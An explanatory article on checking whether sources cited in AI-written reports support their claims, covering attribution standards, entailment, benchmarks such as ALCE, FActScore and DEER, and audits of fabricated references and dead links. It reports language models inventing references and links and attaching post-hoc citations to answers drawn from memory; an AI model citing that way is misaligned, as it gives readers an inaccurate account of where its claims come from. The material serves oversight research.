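# Checking whether cited sources support the claims in AI-written documents

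## What does it mean for a source to support a claim?

Citation checking means comparing a statement in a document with the source cited for it and deciding whether the source supports the statement. Editors and peer reviewers have long done this by hand. The job is now much larger because language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, write a lot of cited prose, and some of their citations are wrong. Citation checking is also a small, measurable case of scalable oversight, the problem of how limited supervisors can judge the work of faster or more capable AI systems.

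A research agent is an AI system that searches many sources and writes a long cited report. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that two such agents gave on average 41 and 113 web addresses per question, compared with 3 to 24 for language models with a search function. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single report may contain hundreds of claims.

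A claim is one checkable statement in a document, usually a sentence or part of one. Suppose a report cites a journal article for this sentence: "Night-shift nurses who took a 20-minute nap made 30 percent fewer medication errors and reported less fatigue." A reader who follows the citation may find any of the following.

| What the reader finds | What is wrong with the citation |
|---|---|
| No such article ever appeared | The reference is fabricated |
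| The link leads to an error page | The link is dead, and the article may or may not have backed the claim |
| An article on nurses' fatigue, with nothing about naps or errors | Right topic, no evidence for the claim |
| An article that reports fewer errors but did not measure fatigue | Only half the claim has backing |
| An article about twelve nurses on one ward, whose authors suspect that naps helped | The claim is stronger than the source |
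| A news story that repeats the figure from another article | The citation is second-hand |
| An article that reports more errors after naps | The source contradicts the claim |

A fabricated reference, a citation to a work that does not exist, is often harder to catch than it sounds. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a re-audit of survey papers about AI, found that the fabricated references followed a common pattern. The title, authors, venue and identifier each looked plausible and came partly from real publications, but no single publication had all of them. The paper calls this a chimeric reference. Looking up the identifier seemed to confirm the citation.

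A dead link may point to a page that used to exist or to one that was invented. Rao and colleagues separate the two cases with the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They class a link as stale if the archive has a copy of the page, and treat the address as made up if it has never had one. The archive has gaps, so a real page that nobody archived is wrongly treated as made up.

The other failures involve a real work that does not support the claim, or supports it poorly. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into nine categories, including wrong numbers, wrong names, reversed findings, over-generalization, partial evidence and no evidence. Some categories are hard to tell apart. Citing a study of Twitter for a claim about all social media is an over-generalization, because the study itself shows that the claim goes too far. With partial evidence,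 the source supports part of the claim but gives no way to judge the rest. Even people who know the categories well disagree about which one applies. When the paper's two annotators relabelled 49 of each other's citations without seeing the original labels, their agreement was 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) instead use a five-level scale: fabricated, misattributed, contradicted, amplified and supported. "Fabricated" here means that the cited source exists but the claim appears nowhere in it, not that the reference is made up. They count only the first two levels as failures, so their failure rate excludes citations to sources that contradict the claim. Published failure rates depend a good deal on where researchers draw such lines.

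In the broader usage, a claim is unsupported if its cited source contradicts it, does not mention it, or backs only part of it. This includes a claim that overstates its source, because the source backs only a weaker version. The second-hand news story does support the sentence about naps, but a reader who wants the evidence has to go to the original, and three news stories that repeat one article are still one piece of evidence.

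### The "according to" test

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) defined support in a way that much later work builds on. Under their standard, Attributable to Identified Sources, presented in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, a source P supports a sentence s if a generic hearer would affirm "According to P, s" with a chosen level of confidence. Put simply, a careful reader of the source who knows the claim's context would agree that the claim holds according to the source.

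The definition includes context because most sentences mean little on their own. In one example from Rashkin and colleagues, a user asks a chatbot about George Harrison's first solo album, then asks how old he was when it was released, and the chatbot replies, "he was 25 years old". No source can support that reply by itself, because a reader can't tell who "he" is or when he was 25. The reader therefore first restates it in full as "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released", then applies the test to that version. Rashkin and colleagues call the restated version an explicature, a term from linguistics. The time of writing is also part of the context. According to Harrison's biography, "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is true if written in 2021 but not if written in 2010.

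Their annotators first read the sentence and the preceding conversation without the source, and answered whether they understood everything in the sentence. They saw the source and judged support only if they said yes. Hiding the source at first turned out to be crucial, because readers who have it tend to be forgiving and may use it to fill the gaps in a vague sentence. A sentence failed the second step if its wording was misleading, if it left out important context, or if it changed even a slight detail.

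The generic hearer is an idealization. Real annotators differ in cultural background and expertise, so an inference that seems obvious to a nurse may seem unjustified to a lawyer. Rashkin and colleagues had five people judge each example and took the majority view. This gives a usable label, but it doesn't settle whether the source supports the claim in borderline cases.

### Textual entailment, the older version

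Computer scientists had worked since the mid-2000s with a similar relation between two short texts, called textual entailment. PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), the record of a contest run by a European research network, defines a text as entailing a hypothesis if people would typically infer the meaning of the hypothesis from the meaning of the text. For example, "Guerrillas killed a peasant in the city of Flores" entails "Guerrillas killed a civilian". Every part of the hypothesis has to follow from the text, but high probability is enough. One text in the contest mentions a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal. The organizers accepted that it entails his death in 1993, although he could in theory have died of his wounds a year later.

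The two standards give the same answer on most pairs of sentences, but they can differ when the reader has background knowledge. The guidelines to the Text Analysis Conference's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011) repeat a later wording of entailment, under which T entails H if a human reading T would typically infer that H is most likely true. Taken literally, this would let an article about naps entail that Paris is in France, because a reader who already knows that fact will still believe it after reading the article. The guidelines exclude such cases with an extra rule that the hypothesis may follow from the text combined with background knowledge, but not from background knowledge alone. The "according to" test needs no extra rule, since nobody would agree that Paris is in France according to the article about naps. It also works better when the reader distrusts the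 source. A sceptical reader of a bad article will not infer that its findings are true, but will agree that they are true according to the article.

How much background knowledge a reader may use is harder to settle. Rashkin and colleagues allow some calculation, such as working out Harrison's age from his date of birth and the album's release date. One example they list as difficult pairs a source that gives the running times of three films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, with the claim that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the reader has to know that the trilogy consists of these three films and assume that all three figures refer to the cinema versions. The annotators had instructions to assume nothing beyond the text, so a very literal one could reject the claim.

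The standards also differ on whether passages can be combined to support a claim. The 2005 contest paired one or two sentences with a single hypothesis, and annotators replaced pronouns so that each pair could be understood on its own. By 2011 contestants had to interpret each sentence using a whole set of news articles, for instance to see that "the Texan" was the cyclist Lance Armstrong, but they still looked for single sentences that entail the hypothesis. Under the newer standard, P may be a set of passages that support the claim only when combined. This suits research agents, which often draw on several documents for one sentence.

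The difference matters in practice because many automatic checkers are entailment models. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) warn that researchers use "attribution" for three separate measurements: whether a passage is on the right topic, whether it supports a sentence in a generated answer, and whether it entails a short fact-checking claim. Of the eight scorers they tested, an entailment model was the best on one set of short answers but did no better than chance on a set of long ones. It was again the best on another long-form set, so length alone does not explain the drop.

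### Existence, support, truth and use

A source must exist to support a claim, but a real source can still fail to support the claim it is cited for. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions, audits existence and support separately. Of 4,649 citations that led to a real record, only 37 percent fully supported the claim beside them.

Whether a source supports a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left factuality and the quality of the source out of their standard. If the article about naps reports a 30 percent drop in errors, but a later and much larger trial finds no drop, the sentence in the imagined report is fully supported and probably false. A claim can also be true even though the article cited for it is about something else.

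Huang and colleagues argue that judging reports by their own citations confuses support by a text with support by scientific consensus. They add that it fails to catch sources that are outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, as well as claims that have no citation. They prefer to check each claim against the wider literature. Their objection is sound, but their alternative is a much bigger task, and they say verifying a single claim can take hours. Whether a cited source supports a claim is a narrower question, which a reader can often answer by consulting that source alone.

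*CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a claim in a report has a citation, whether the citation supports it, and whether the source is the right one to rely on when sources conflict. Cryptocurrency figures can change within hours, so a number that matches a page from the day before may already be wrong. Seo and colleagues score the choice of source separately. A personal blog gets 1 out of 5 for a medical question and 4 out of 5 for an everyday one such as cooking. Of the ten models they tested, the one whose answers matched their sources most closely ranked sixth at choosing suitable sources.

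A source can support a sentence even if the model didn't use it to write that sentence. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the model also relied on the document. A model may instead answer from what it memorized in training and then attach a passage that happens to agree, which the paper calls post-rationalization.

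Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether models rely on the passages they are given. They asked a model a question, gave it five retrieved passages, and picked a value, typically a date, that appeared in both the passages and the answer. They then replaced that value throughout the passages with a false one and asked again. A model relying on the passages would give the false value, while one answering from memory would repeat the original. Across six fairly small open models, between 1.2 and 15.7 percent of claims came from memory. The figure depends on the set-up, and for one model it rose from 4.6 to 16.3 percent as the false date moved further from the true one. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, estimated that about one in seven citations was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia.

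A support check cannot detect post-rationalization, because the passage does support the claim. Abbas and colleagues add an experiment in which an entailment model could not tell claims from memory apart from claims based on the passages. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the checker was inaccurate. The researchers had tampered with the passages and removed the original date from each one, so the claims from memory were unsupported and a good checker should have caught them. Where a claim came from hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the article supports it. It matters more to anyone trying to predict errors, since a model that answers from memory will cite correctly only as long as its memory and the source agree.

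### Counting support

Two measures combine judgments about individual claims and citations into scores for a whole document. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines citation recall as the share of claims that their cited sources fully support, and citation precision as the share of citations that help support the claim they are attached to. The paper treats each sentence as one claim. Suppose a report has five sentences and six citations, A to F.

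| Sentence | Citations | What the sources contain | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A backs all of it | Yes | A |
| 2 | B, C | B backs one half, C the other | Yes | B, C |
| 3 | D | D backs one half, nothing backs the other | No | None |
| 4 | E, F | E backs all of it, F is about something else | Yes | E |
| 5 | None | | No | None |

Three of the five sentences have full support, so recall is 3/5, or 60 percent. Four of the six citations count, so precision is 4/6, or 67 percent. B and C each back only half a sentence, but they count because a partial citation counts if the citations together back the whole sentence and none of them does so alone. D does not meet that condition. Sentence 5 lowers recall even if it is obvious, because this scheme requires a source for every statement about the outside world.

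Either number can mislead on its own. A report that attached every page on the web to every sentence would have high recall but very low precision. A report that cited a source for one easily supported sentence and none for the rest would have perfect precision but low recall. Some researchers therefore report the harmonic mean of the two, which is 63 percent here. None of these figures distinguishes a source that contradicts the sentence from one that is irrelevant to it.

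Recall and precision describe the document. Two other measures describe the performance of whoever checks it, either a checker (a program, often a language model) or a reviewer (a person making the same judgment). The hit rate is the share of unsupported claims that the checker or reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of supported claims they wrongly flag. If 20 of 100 claims are unsupported, the hit rate is calculated from those 20 and the false alarm rate from the other 80.

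| | Unsupported claims | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 8 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 72 |

The program flagged 15 of the 20 unsupported claims, a hit rate of 75 percent, and 8 of the 80 supported ones, a false alarm rate of 10 percent. To calculate these rates, researchers need to know beforehand which claims are unsupported. They either have people judge every claim or plant errors and record where they are. The share of correct verdicts is a poor substitute for the two rates, since a program that never flagged anything would be right about 80 of these 100 claims.

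The workload also depends on how common unsupported claims are. If only 40 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, the same checker flags 30 of those 40 and 96 of the 960 supported claims, so about three in four flags are false alarms.

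## How is a long document turned into claims that can be checked?

To check a document's citations, a program splits the text into claims, restores the context each claim needs, and links each claim to its citations. It then fetches the sources, finds the relevant passages, judges whether they support each claim, and combines the verdicts into a score. Every step involves choices that can change the result. The invented paragraph below, which has four sentences and two citations, shows the effects of some of these choices.

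| Sentence | Citation | What the sources contain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Night-shift nurses who took a 20-minute nap made 30 percent fewer medication errors and reported less fatigue. | A | A backs the drop in errors but has nothing on fatigue |
| 2. The effect was largest after 4 a.m. | None | A backs this, B does not mention it |
| 3. Surgeons who napped also made fewer errors. | B | B backs this |
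| 4. One in five hospitals now allows such naps. | None | Neither mentions it |

### ALCE, the first automatic benchmark

Before 2023, researchers mostly paid people to judge citations. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that automated this judgment. The researchers gave language models a question and a few 100-word passages from Wikipedia or a web crawl, and asked for an answer that cited them. Most of the pipeline was unnecessary because each sentence counted as one claim, its citations were in brackets inside it, and the researchers already had the passages, which were short enough to compare in full.

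ALCE measures citation recall by scoring each sentence. It joins all the passages cited for the sentence and uses an entailment model to check whether the combined text supports it. The sentence scores 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A sentence without a citation also scores 0.

For citation precision, write φ(P, s) for the model's output on passages P and sentence s, and C for all the citations of that sentence. ALCE calls a citation c irrelevant if

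φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1.

A citation is irrelevant if its passage does not entail the sentence by itself and the other cited passages entail the sentence without it. A citation scores 1 if its sentence has full support and the citation is not irrelevant.

This rule penalizes some useful citations. Suppose a sentence about errors and fatigue cites three articles. The first supports only the part about errors, and the other two together support the whole sentence. ALCE counts the first article as irrelevant. The human judges in the study by Liu, Zhang and Liang could mark such a citation as partial support. Gao and colleagues knew of the problem but had no model that could recognize partial support. They tried ChatGPT, and it did poorly.

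ALCE's scores were close to those of human judges, except in one experiment. The researchers had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the best ALCE recall. Average recall rose from 75.3 to 83.9 percent when measured by ALCE, but only from 74.7 to 79.3 percent when judged by people. Part of the apparent gain came from selecting answers that the entailment model scored too highly.

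Good citation scores are also weak evidence that an answer is useful. An answer that copied the top search result and cited it scored 99.4 percent on both measures. ALCE therefore also scores fluency and correctness, and the copied passage scored poorly on fluency.

### Splitting the text into claims

Under ALCE, sentence 1 scores 0, the same as a sentence that is entirely made up. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by splitting text into atomic facts, short sentences that each contain one piece of information. In the ChatGPT biographies it studied, sentences contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40 percent of sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. A language model made the first split and people corrected it. A text's FActScore is the share of its atomic facts that a chosen reference work, in this case Wikipedia, supports. The score ignores the text's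 own citations. Later citation checkers split text similarly but compare each claim with the source cited for it.

It is also hard to decide how finely to split a sentence, and the choice changes the share of facts that have support. Sentence 1 contains at least two facts, one about errors and one about fatigue, and if it is split into those two, half have support. A more thorough program might also list that the nurses worked at night, that they napped, and that the nap lasted 20 minutes. Then four of the five facts have support. FActScore weights every fact equally, so a text full of easy details can score well even if its main finding is wrong.

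Min and colleagues also assume that the reference work does not contradict itself and that nobody could dispute whether it supports a fact. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting both assumptions. They warn that the method does not suit debatable facts or sources that often conflict, which rules out many questions people give to research agents.

SAFE, a method from 2024, also splits text into individual facts but checks them with Google Search, as *HalluLens* (2025) describes. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced the search engine with a program that looks things up in Wikipedia. The resulting counts per answer still correlated fairly well with SAFE's, at 0.93 for supported facts, but the correlation was lower, at 0.82, for unsupported facts, which are the ones a checker is meant to find.

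FActScore and SAFE try to verify everything, but much ordinary text consists of advice, opinion or hypothetical examples. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) therefore extracts only claims that evidence could plausibly prove true or false. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster version of the method, such a claim describes a single event or state and keeps the details needed to identify it. "Nurses made fewer errors" leaves out too much, because it doesn't specify which nurses or under what conditions. The filter avoids useless checks, but a factual claim misclassified as an opinion is never checked.

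A program can also overlook claims. For *DEER*, a benchmark for reports written by research agents, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people extract 728 claims from two reports. The language model they chose for the task found about 91 percent of them. They give the model the whole report but have it extract claims from only 20 sentences at a time, because models tend to miss things in the middle of a long text. If the model misses a wrong claim, that claim cannot lower the report's score.

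### Restoring the context

"The effect was largest after 4 a.m." cannot be checked on its own because it doesn't say which effect. In DEER, the annotators replace pronouns with what they refer to, and the model is given the full report so that it can do the same. The model might rewrite this sentence as "The drop in medication errors among night-shift nurses who napped was largest after 4 a.m.", which A supports. But "the effect" could also mean the change in fatigue. If the model chose that reading, it would produce a claim that A does not support, and the model's mistake would be counted as an error in the document.

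In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) check sentences more or less as written. This avoids the risk that rewriting a sentence will change its meaning, but their judge is given only the sentence and the cited page, without the surrounding text that would show what a phrase like "the effect" refers to.

The truth of one claim can also depend on another. If a biography invents a film and then describes its reviews, there is little point in looking for the reviews. The annotators for FActScore labelled such follow-on facts "irrelevant" and did not look them up. The published percentages show that these facts still count against the text, so one invention can lower its score by several points.

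### Linking claims to citations

A program can often find the citations without a language model. Research agents usually write in Markdown, a notation for headings, links and other formatting. Onweller and colleagues use a parser, a program that follows fixed rules, to turn the report into a tree of its parts and pick out the links, footnotes and numbered references. It expands a range such as 1–3 into three references and ignores blocks of code, where brackets have other meanings. A parser gives the same result every time and cannot invent a link. But it uses only the form of the text, so it cannot detect that sentence 2 continues sentence 1.

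*ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to find the cited statements and match each one to its source. A model can handle unusual formatting and use the meaning of the text. But it can also match a statement to the wrong source, and these errors are harder to spot than a parser's because they follow no fixed rule.

Sentences that have no citation are harder to handle. ALCE marks them all as failing. In the scheme of Onweller and colleagues, a citation at the end of a passage also covers the uncited sentences before it, because models often put one reference after several related claims. In the example, this rule links sentence 2 to B, the article about surgeons, so the claim fails even though A supports it.

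Han and colleagues instead have a language model decide which earlier sentences a sentence depends on. If R(s) is the set of those earlier sentences and C(s) the citations in sentence s itself, the program checks s against

V(s) = C(s) ∪ the citations of every sentence in R(s).

Sentence 2 depends on sentence 1, so it inherits A. The method sorts every claim into one of six types.

| Type | Meaning | Checked against a source? |
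|---|---|---|
| A | Explicit: the sentence has its own citation | Yes |
| B | Implicit: the citation is earlier in the same section or paragraph | Yes |
| C | Implicit: the citation is in a previous section or paragraph | Yes |
| D | A recap, such as a sentence in the conclusion | No |
| E | Common knowledge, an opinion or the author's own result | No |
| F | Sourceless: the claim needs a source but the report gives none | No |

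The conference slides for *DEER* illustrate this with a passage about solar panels. A cited sentence gives their laboratory efficiency. The next sentence credits the improvement to layers of different materials and inherits the citation. The last sentence says the panels can withstand Category 4 hurricanes. This claim is sourceless because nothing earlier in the text supports it.

On 131 implicit claims, this method found about 74 percent of the correct citations, and about 71 percent of the citations it found were correct. A simpler rule, which takes every citation within a fixed distance of the claim, found 93 percent of the correct citations at its widest setting, but only 56 percent of the citations it took were correct. Missing sources make the check too strict, while extra sources make it too lenient because any one of them may happen to support the claim.

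The test covered only claims that the model had already put in the right category. The model was not very good at categorizing claims, scoring about 68 out of 100 for agreement with the annotators. Categorization errors matter because a claim wrongly labeled common knowledge is never compared with a source.

For uncited statements, Li and colleagues instead discard common knowledge, then have two language models with web access judge each remaining statement three times. They take the majority of the six votes. This tests whether a statement is true, not whether a cited source supports it, so sentence 4 might well pass even though the paragraph gives the reader no source for it.

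### Fetching the source

ALCE didn't have to fetch its sources, but checkers for research agents have to download live web pages, and some pages are missing, behind a paywall or closed to automated visitors. A failed download doesn't show whether the page supports the claim, since a reader with a library subscription might be able to open an article that the program can't.

Pipelines differ in how they record sources that cannot be accessed. Onweller and colleagues score whether the link works separately from whether the page supports the claim. The annotators for DEER label a claim "error" if they cannot access its source. They checked 100 claims and found 82 supported and 5 not supported. The paper does not break down the other 13, but "error" is the only other label in the protocol. The share of supported claims is 82 percent if those 13 count as failures and 94 percent (82 of 87) if they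 are left out.

Changed pages are harder to detect, because the download succeeds. Suppose a hospital's website reported a 30 percent drop in errors when a research agent read it, and the hospital later corrected the figure to 20 percent. A checker that visits the page after the correction will reject a claim that matched its source when the agent wrote it. A checker can also accept a claim that the old page did not support, if the new version happens to agree with it.

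One remedy is to save what the agent read. Eswaran and colleagues compare claims with the recorded output of the agent's searches and other tools. This shows whether the agent reported its material accurately, even if a cited page has since changed. It does not show whether the page a reader opens today supports the claim, and someone who has only the finished report cannot repeat the check.

Some pipelines also shorten the page. Onweller and colleagues use 5,000 characters of a source, which is less than a thousand words, to judge whether it is on the right topic. A short extract is often enough for that, but it may not be enough to check a specific figure, which could be in a table near the end of a long article. Evidence can also be lost when a program joins several sources. *ALiiCE* (2024) points out that the passages ALCE joins can exceed the length its entailment model can handle, so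 some of the evidence is cut off.

### Finding the passage and giving a verdict

A long article costs more to read and contains much that is irrelevant to the claim. DEER's cheaper mode splits each source into chunks of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), ranks them by similarity to the claim, and shows the judge only the two most similar. This reduced the cost of checking 1,000 claims from $3.46 to $0.95, but it also lowered accuracy from 91.6 to 87.3 out of 100.

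A poor search can lead the judge to reject a supported claim or accept an overstated one. If the drop in errors appears only in a table that shares few words with sentence 1, the search may miss the table, and the judge will then reject a supported claim. If the abstract reports the drop but a later paragraph explains that it disappeared once the researchers allowed for workload, the search may return only the abstract, and the judge may accept an overstatement. Li and colleagues have a language model pick out the best passage before it gives a verdict, and they keep that passage for a person to inspect. A reviewer who sees only the saved passage would still miss the later paragraph about workload.

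Judges also differ in the verdicts they can give. DEER instructs its judge to distinguish a source that contradicts a claim from one that lacks the information. The judge used by Onweller and colleagues gives 0 in both cases, and also when it is uncertain. Eswaran and colleagues use a separate label, "derived", for claims that follow from the material by addition or simple inference. The running time of the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy would get this label, whereas a judge with only two labels would have to accept or reject it.

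Another choice is whether to judge a sentence's sources together or one at a time. ALCE combines them, so two articles that each support half of a sentence can together support all of it. Onweller and colleagues score the sentence against each source separately, so the same sentence would probably fail against both articles, because each supports only half of it.

### Combining the verdicts

The table below shows how the rules of ALCE and DEER apply to the example, assuming that every step works perfectly and that sentence 1 contains two claims.

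| | ALCE (citation recall) | DEER (claim factuality) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | Fails, because A has nothing on fatigue | Errors pass, fatigue fails |
| Sentence 2 | Fails, because it has no citation | Passes, because it inherits A |
| Sentence 3 | Passes | Passes |
| Sentence 4 | Fails, because it has no citation | Left out as sourceless |
| Score | 1 of 4 sentences, 25 percent | 3 of 4 claims, 75 percent |

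Both scores are correct. ALCE's 25 percent is the share of sentences that a reader can fully confirm from their attached citations. DEER's 75 percent covers only claims with a traceable source and is the share of those that the source supports. DEER calls this claim factuality, but it measures support and doesn't reflect the missing source for sentence 4. DEER reports that gap separately as evidence coverage, which here is four of five claims, or 80 percent. The rules of Onweller and colleagues would give another result, one in three. Sentence 1 fails because of the part about fatigue, sentence 2 fails because it is checked against the wrong article, sentence 3 passes, and sentence 4 is left out because it has no citation to test.

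Now suppose A is behind a paywall, so the two claims in sentence 1 and the one in sentence 2 can no longer be checked. DEER's published formula still counts them in the total, so the score falls from 75 to 25 percent. A pipeline that left them out would report 100 percent, based only on the claim about surgeons.

Differences this large also occur with real data. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the citations of several models by ALCE's rules and by its own. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, precision was 39.5 percent under ALCE's rules and 72.3 percent under the paper's own, while recall hardly changed, at 23.7 and 26.1 percent. The names of measures can also be misleading. Eswaran and colleagues use "citation preciseness" to mean the share of claims that have any citation, whether or not it supports them.

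If the score is just the share of claims that are supported, a document can also score well by saying little. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she became queen. VeriScore corrects for this by also counting supported claims. If S of a text's N claims are supported, then P = S/N and R = min(S/K, 1), where the target K is typically the median number of supported claims in the answers of all the models tested. The final score is the harmonic mean of P and R, 2PR/(P + R). With a target of 20, a text with five claims, all supported, has P = 1 and R = 0.25, so it scores 0.4. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses this formula, with GPT-5 as the underlying model. However, the target favors longer texts, and the reader of a report may not want a longer one.

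An automatic judge can give a document an accurate overall score and still be wrong about individual claims. Min and colleagues compared two automatic judges on the same biographies. ChatGPT was better at judging single facts, but most of its errors were accepting unsupported facts, so it often overestimated the overall score. A method based on a smaller model made more errors, but they largely cancelled out, and its overall scores were closer to those of the human judges for two of the three systems tested. Accurate overall scores are enough for ranking AI systems, but someone correcting a report needs to know which claims are wrong.

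## How often do citations in AI-written documents fail?

Fabricated references make up less than half a percent of references in most large collections of scientific papers, but the share is rising fast. Citations to real sources that do not support the claim are much more common. In audits of AI systems from 2025 and 2026, they made up about a tenth to more than half of all citations, depending on the model, the task and the definition of support.

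### Fabricated references in scientific papers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. Three hold mostly preprints (papers posted before peer review): arXiv (physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds published biomedical articles.

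The researchers searched for each title in two large scholarly indexes and found 95.1 percent of them. A language model then removed items that were not academic works and corrected titles that the software had misread, which left 1.54 percent without a match. Finally, the researchers searched Google Scholar for the rest. Some of the remaining references were real works with odd formatting or works that no index covers, so the researchers did not label any single reference as fabricated. They treated the share of unmatched references from before language models were widely used as the normal error rate and counted only the excess.

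| Collection | Estimated share of references fabricated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| bioRxiv | 0.21 percent | 478 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27 percent | 8,140 |
| arXiv | 0.39 percent | 3,353 |
| SSRN | 1.91 percent | 767 |

The paper's total for 2025, 146,932 fabricated references, is partly a projection, because the researchers assumed that the trends up to August would continue until December. They also attributed all the excess unmatched references after 2022 to language models, though other changes may have made references harder to match. That attribution has some support, since the excess was larger in fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44). Other features of the method make the total too low. Only titles are checked, so a real title with invented authors passes. A title also passes if Google Scholar shows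 several papers citing it, and the researchers found a growing number of works there that exist only as references in other papers.

Nobody knows which models produced these fabricated references. Their steepest growth began in mid-2024, about 18 months after the release of ChatGPT. Most affected papers contain only a few of them. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points, so editors can't solve the problem by rejecting a few obviously bad papers. In a set of bioRxiv preprints, 85 percent of the fabricated references remained in the published journal versions.

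A letter to *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz and colleagues, published in May 2026, gives a much lower rate. The University of Eastern Finland, where one co-author works, reports that the team checked 97.1 million references in PubMed Central articles published between January 2023 and February 2026. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 articles, or about one reference in 24,000. But the share of articles with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

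Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 is equivalent to one reference in 370, more than 60 times the rate in the letter. Part of the gap is due to timing, since the letter's figure is an average over three years, including 2023, when fabrication was rare. Differences in method probably explain more. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), which compares the two audits, notes that Topaz and colleagues verified only references with a DOI (a permanent identifier for publications) or a PubMed number, so their count excludes fabricated references that had neither. According to Practical Neurology, the team also estimated how many of the references they flagged were fabricated, but not how many fabricated references they missed. The 4,046 cases are therefore best read as a minimum, while Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too high or too low.

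Smaller audits show the same rise. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) examined computational linguistics conferences and found fabricated references in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28 percent) and 275 from 2025 (2.59 percent). *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) checked suspicious references in computing education research by hand. At the field's main US conference, confirmed fabrications rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

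When fabricated references are rare, a detector's mistakes can account for most of the fabrications it reports. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* reported that 17 percent of references in surveys of AI research were fabricated. The corrected figure was about 0.14 percent, because most of the supposed fabrications came from errors in extracting and classifying the references. At that rate, a detector that wrongly flagged 1 percent of real references would produce about seven false alarms for every fabricated reference.

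### Invented and dead links in AI answers

Authors may remove some bad references before they publish, so the rate of bad references in published papers does not show how often AI systems produce them. Rao and colleagues instead tested links taken directly from the output of ten AI systems from 2024 and 2025. The table shows results for five of these systems. A link counts as invented if it is dead and has no archived copy.

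| System | Links tested | Dead | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5 percent | 13.3 percent |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1 percent | 3.5 percent |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8 percent | 8.8 percent |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5 percent | 3.2 percent |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9 percent | 4.8 percent |

Across the ten systems, the share of links that were invented ranged from 3 to 13 percent, and the share that were dead from 5 to 18 percent. The paper reports that research agents invent links more often than models with a search function (10.7 percent against 4.8 percent). But Google's agent supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links, so the agents' figure mostly reflects one product. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share of its links than six of the eight search models did.

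Most of the dead links from OpenAI's agent had archived copies, which suggests that the agent found real pages through an outdated index. None of the dead links from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had archived copies, so those models may have invented the addresses.

In a second test, which covered 168,021 links, 4.2 percent of the links from Gemini 2.5 Pro were dead, compared with 8.5 percent from GPT-5.1 and 9.4 percent from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate also varied by subject, from 5.4 percent in business to 11.4 percent in theology.

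Dead links are fairly easy to prevent. When Rao and colleagues gave the three models a tool for testing links, the share of dead links in GPT-5.1's answers fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent, and the other two models also ended below 1 percent. Between 10 and 20 percent of links remained unclassified, largely because of paywalls and sites that block bots.

A citation may point to a real source from an unrelated field, and checking only that the source exists would not catch this error. *BizSage* (2026) audited literature surveys written by several research agents. One agent, InternAgent-1.5, produced only five fabricated citations in twenty surveys, but about 40 percent of its valid citations came from unrelated fields.

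### Real sources that do not support the claim

*OpenBioRQ* measured both kinds of failure on the same citations. GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, three open-weight models from 2026 (anyone can download them), searched biomedical databases and attempted unsolved research questions. Only 0.7 percent of the 4,863 identifiers they cited did not exist. In one case, a model cited a real article for a COVID-19 vaccine's efficacy figure. The figure was roughly right, but the article was about eye disease and did not mention vaccines.

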